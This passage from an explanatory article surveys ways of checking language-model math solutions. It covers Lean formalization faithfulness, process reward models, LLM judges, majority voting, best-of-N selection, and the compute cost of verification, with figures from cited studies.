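The same thing can happen within a single step. Suppose a step in the cosine solution had read "cos 208° = cos 152° because cosine repeats every 180°." The reason is false but the equation is true, so if the model translates only the equation, Lean will accept a proof that uses the correct symmetry, and the step will pass. Lean can catch the error only if the model also translates the reason as a separate claim.

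Requiring a model to write a complete Lean proof after its reasoning can also backfire. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* used such proofs to train a model, and both its answers and its written reasoning were worse than in the comparison run without them.

### Translating back into words

Translating the formal statement back into words, as HERMES does, would expose the error in the prime-number step, because the result would be "43 is prime" rather than a claim about every n.

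This works less well when the error lies in a definition. The faulty version of Fermat's theorem comes back as a statement about natural numbers, which many readers take to mean positive ones. Zhang and colleagues give a harder case, about a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook result, that the set must contain the identity matrix, assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Translated back into words, the false Lean statement would read almost exactly like the textbook.

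Comparing a statement with its formal version phrase by phrase may help locate a mismatch. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built a test set of 460 statements with 4,982 labelled links between phrases and their formal counterparts. The test set includes the definitions that each statement depends on. A reader would need these definitions to notice the problem with the zero matrix.

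### Comparing several translations

Another remedy is to produce several translations and test whether they are equivalent. For two formal statements A and B, the system looks for a Lean proof that A implies B and another that B implies A. But if Lean can prove B without using A, then "A implies B" holds for any A, so Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from.

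They applied this test to 183 pairs of translations that the judges had accepted, and found proofs in both directions for 61.7%. All 46 pairs with essentially the same wording in Lean passed, compared with 48.9% of those that expressed the claim differently. The pairs that failed may still be equivalent, because the search can miss a proof that is hard to find.

Equivalence is better evidence when the translations come from models that make different mistakes. If two models both omit the condition that excludes 0 from Fermat's theorem, their translations will be equivalent but false.

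### Having people read the statements

People can skip the proof and read only the statement, since Lean has already checked the proof. A mathematician who knows Lean can quickly read a statement as short as Fermat's theorem. But a statement may depend on many definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The relevant definitions for the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines.

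Reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. Three of them scored the faulty matrix statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In a random sample of another system's translations, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. Checks in Lean later showed that a majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

A proof can be evidence that the formal statement is right. Xena considers this the strongest evidence for the formal statement of the classification. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the list incorrect, and then no proof would exist. But as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out, checks that catch false statements cannot tell the intended statement from a different one that is also true. The Lean code for Lech's conjecture proves a corollary, and only a comparison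 with the paper shows that the main theorem is missing.

Step checking usually involves many short statements. A person who reviews the translation of every step has to read the whole solution twice, once in words and once in Lean, and might find it quicker to check the original steps.

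## Which verifiers improve final answers, and at what cost

A verifier that is better at locating errors does not necessarily choose better answers. Gadetsky and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Each of ten process reward models (PRMs) then picked the solution it scored highest. Averaged over the three sets, every PRM's accuracy was between 60.0% and 60.8%, including 60.1% for uPRM, which was trained without labels. Picking a correct solution whenever one existed would have given 69.1%.

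Two of the ten, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, are 25 points apart at locating errors on ProcessBench. Here both scored 60.4%.

One reason is that choosing a solution is easier than finding the step where it goes wrong. A verifier can reject the cosine solution with the answer 28 just by scoring it below one with the answer 152, even if it marks the wrong step as the error. The verifier also makes no difference when all eight solutions are right or all are wrong.

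The test may also be too small to distinguish the PRMs, since some of their scores varied by a point or two between runs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found larger differences on MATH-500 with six solvers and between 8 and 128 solutions per problem. Average accuracy ranged from 72.1% for one reward model to 74.4% for the paper's own, except for a PRM trained on machine-generated step labels, which did much worse.

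### What choosing requires

A verifier can agree well with human labels overall and still choose badly among solutions to the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scored response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

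Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better responses than others, which doesn't help with choosing between responses to the same prompt. A step verifier could likewise do well on a benchmark partly by recognising hard problems. Ties also made choosing harder, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg instead asked which of two responses was better, the method captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. That test included some deliberately bad responses, which made it easier.

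The two kinds of verifier error also matter differently when there are many solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-N for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, a the chance of accepting a wrong one and b the chance of rejecting a right one. With enough solutions, at least one is almost sure to be accepted, and a random accepted solution is right with probability

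p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose 30% of solutions are right, and the verifier accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. An answer chosen at random from the accepted solutions is then right 66% of the time. Halving the false acceptances raises this to 79%, but halving the false rejections raises it only to 67%, because there are usually other right solutions to choose from. Balanced F1 gives the two error rates equal weight, so it can rank verifiers in the wrong order for this use.

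The formula assumes that the verifier's errors are independent. If the solver keeps repeating a wrong argument that the verifier accepts, sampling more solutions won't help.

### Reranking, search and refinement

A verifier can also be useful in one role and not in another. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests three roles separately. The paper compares ten judges, which are language models fine-tuned to assess responses, with reward models and an ordinary prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks cover mathematics, programming and following instructions.

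For reranking and search, the score is

h = (accuracy with the judge − greedy accuracy) / (perfect-choice accuracy − greedy accuracy).

Greedy accuracy is what the solver achieves with a single response in which it always takes the most probable token. A judge with a negative h therefore does worse than no judge at all. The refinement score is a ratio, and it exceeds 1 only if revising beats both the greedy response and reranking. These are some of the averages:

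| Evaluator | Reranking | Step-level search | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

In reranking, each judge chose among ten complete responses. Comparing them in pairs usually worked better than rating each one from 1 to 5, because the judges gave top ratings to too many responses. The prompted Llama did about as well as the greedy baseline. Fine-tuned judges of similar size did somewhat better in mathematics but often worse in programming.

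In step-level search, the solver generated ten candidates for the next step, the judge kept five, and the solver continued each of those in two ways. The 7B PRM beat judges ten times its size. The judges had learned to assess finished responses, whereas a PRM learns to score partial ones.

Refinement failed for every judge tested. The judge wrote a critique, the solver revised its response, and the cycle could repeat nine times. Judges sometimes praised the clarity of responses that contained mistakes. They also demanded stylistic changes to responses that were already correct, and the revisions sometimes made them wrong. These judges were built on models from 2024 or earlier, and Huang and Yang's results on olympiad proofs suggest that stronger models may benefit from critiques.

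### Majority voting as the baseline

No judge in JETTS reliably beat majority voting on math problems. On GSM8K, only two of the 70B judges clearly beat it, and only with fairly weak solvers.

To beat majority voting, a verifier has to overrule wrong majorities without overruling many right ones. Suppose the majority is right on 70% of problems, and a minority has the right answer on another 10%. A verifier that overrules one in twenty correct majorities loses 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. To match majority voting, it then has to choose the right answer on 35% of the problems where only a minority has it.

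*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* shows how combining votes and scores can help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 32 solutions per problem, and a 1.5B model trained on final answers scored them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
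| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N did worse than majority voting on both AIME sets. With more solutions, a wrong one is more likely to get the top score. Pessimistic verification guards against this by taking the average score for each answer and subtracting 0.5 · ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of solutions that gave that answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times.

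Voting is a weaker baseline when the solver keeps making the same mistake. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned sequences of tool calls. When the researchers repeated the sampling with Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won the vote again on 24 of 25 tasks. In *AgentProcessBench*, majority voting over eight attempts scored 49.1% on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, while choosing the best attempt every time would have scored 77.4%. Combining judgements of the steps with judgements of the outcome improved the choice for every solver tested. Plain majority voting can't be used for proofs, because they have no short final answer to count.

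### More solutions or more checking

Comparisons at the same number of solutions favour verifiers, because they leave out the compute spent on checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count it with the formula

C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of critiques per solution, and λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. If critiques are twice as long as solutions, eight solutions with 32 critiques each take as much compute as 520 solutions with none.

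The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, wrote the solutions and the critiques. In the table, the multiples compare the compute used for critiques and best-of-N with the compute that majority voting needed to reach its peak:

| Solver and problems | Critic | Compute to match the peak | Compute for the gain shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
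| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The last two gains are uncertain because they amount to about two problems out of 128 and one out of 30. The finding that voting wins at low budgets is more secure, since it held for every solver and problem set tested.

Checking helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, which is harder than MATH, the fine-tuned 8B critic almost doubled the peak score of majority voting, but used 256 times the compute. When prompted as a critic without fine-tuning, this small model needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

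For the fine-tuned 8B critic, the best number of solutions grew with the budget C as C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39. At ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often.

### Searching with an imperfect verifier

Guided search can find solutions that the solver would rarely write unaided, but it also gives the verifier's mistakes more influence. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, propose a method, VGSC, that uses the verifier during writing without always following its top choice:

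1. The solver proposes a next step.
2. One PRM estimates the probability V that the step is correct. Another model estimates the probability Q that a solution continuing from it will reach the right answer.
3. The method accepts the step with probability (V · Q)^α. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores.
4. After writing five solutions this way, it takes a majority vote.

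The exponent α sets how strongly the scores affect whether a step is accepted. Take two steps with V = 0.9, one with Q = 0.8 and the other with Q = 0.4. At α = 1, their chances of acceptance are 0.72 and 0.36. At α = 5, they are 0.19 and 0.006.

Fadeeva and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the solver and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the step verifier. Accuracy in this table is the average over five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and compute is in trillions of arithmetic operations per problem:

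| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 56.2 | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Beam search on V | 46.0 | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search on Q | 58.7 | 12,337 | 211.4 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290.2 |

Beam search on V did worse than a single unguided solution, which averaged 47.9%. It did well on MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data, but badly on science and common sense. A focus on validity can mislead a search. On an olympiad problem that defines a sequence by xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + 1 and asks about primes, the search kept calculating further terms. Each step was correct and scored 1.000, but the search never got to the argument about primes.

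VGSC was also more stable than beam search when the researchers added random noise to the scores. It still averaged 61.8% with V alone and 62.4% with Q alone, so most of its lead over beam search comes from random acceptance and voting. The comparison with majority voting is less fair, because VGSC used more than six times as much compute. VGSC also needs a trained model for Q.

VGSC can still fail when the verifier gives high scores to solutions that take the wrong approach. One question asked whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. Majority voting got this right, but the PRM gave higher scores to solutions that compared the words' meanings, so weighted voting and VGSC both answered no. The solutions that reached the right answer also used bad reasoning, so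 their low PRM scores were partly justified.

### The cost of checking 16 solutions

Suppose a model has written 16 solutions of ten steps each. To compare the costs of checking them, assume that:

- the problem has 200 tokens and each step has 60, so the solver wrote 9,600 tokens;
- a critique of one step takes 300 tokens, and a critique of a whole solution takes 1,000;
- translating a step into Lean takes 150 tokens, and one attempt at a proof takes 500;
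- the system stores text it has already read, so it reads the problem and each solution once;
- instructions are short enough to ignore.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of every step | 160 | 9,800 | 48,000 |
| One critique per solution | 16 | 9,800 | 16,000 |
| Verdict probabilities, one pass per solution | 16 | 9,800 | 0 |
| Trained PRM, one pass per solution | 16 | 9,800 | 0 |
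| One proof attempt per step | 320 | 33,800 | 104,000 |

The proof attempts also require 160 runs of Lean. The prover reads each translated step, so that row has more tokens read. If all the models are the same size, reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one. In table order, the methods then take about 5.9, 2.6, 1, 1 and 14 times as much compute as writing the solutions.

These ratios depend heavily on the assumptions. If a reasoning model writes 8,000 tokens per critique, one critique per solution takes as much compute as the proof attempts. Safe allows up to 16 attempts per proof, which could raise the tokens written for proofs alone to 1.28 million. Comparing solutions in pairs, as in JETTS, would take 120 comparisons instead of 16 ratings.

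A single pass requires little compute only if the verifier is small compared with the solver. In Fadeeva and colleagues' test, adding the PRM to a 25-solution vote increased compute more than fivefold, because the PRM is nearly five times the solver's size. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, the 1.5B verifier added only 2% to the compute of a 32B solver. That verifier also read only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it.

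The gap between a single pass and a written critique is even wider in running time. On one GPU, the 1.5B verifier scored 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds. A 32B critic that wrote two critiques of each solution took 3,424 seconds, more than twice as long as it took to write the solutions.

Training a verifier takes extra compute, but only once. Gadetsky and colleagues' training runs took 34 GPU-hours with human labels and 44 without. At 3,424 seconds per problem, critiques would use 44 GPU-hours after only about 46 problems. With shorter critiques, training would save compute only after many more problems. This estimate leaves out the work of collecting solutions and labels, failed training runs, and retraining when the solver changes.

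### Conditions that favour each method

For a small number of problems, a prompted critic is usually the practical choice, since it needs no labels or training. A trained PRM makes more sense for a service that checks thousands of similar solutions a day, or for guided search, which needs a score at every step. If the provider reveals token probabilities, reading a verdict from them takes about as much compute per solution as running a PRM of the same size and needs no training, so the choice depends on accuracy. In Chegini and Feizi's search tests, a large model's probabilities worked as well as a PRM when the solver was weak.

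Lu and colleagues found that prompted checking helped most in mathematics and logic. For short-answer questions in other subjects, majority voting is a sensible default because PRMs trained on mathematics may mislead there. Proof attempts suit steps that a model can translate faithfully into Lean.

The more harm a missed error would do, the more checking is worth paying for. If a check costs $1 and lowers the chance of missing an error from 5% to 2%, it pays for itself when a missed error would cost more than about $33. A vote may be enough for a practice quiz, but a calculation that engineers will build on may justify running several critiques and rejecting the solution if any finds a real error, or attempting a formal proof.

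Combining methods can also save compute. For the 16 solutions, a PRM could score them all and a critic could then examine the three highest-scoring ones. This would take about 14,800 tokens of reading and writing, compared with 25,800 for critiques of all 16. But if the PRM gives every correct solution a low score, the critic will never receive one.
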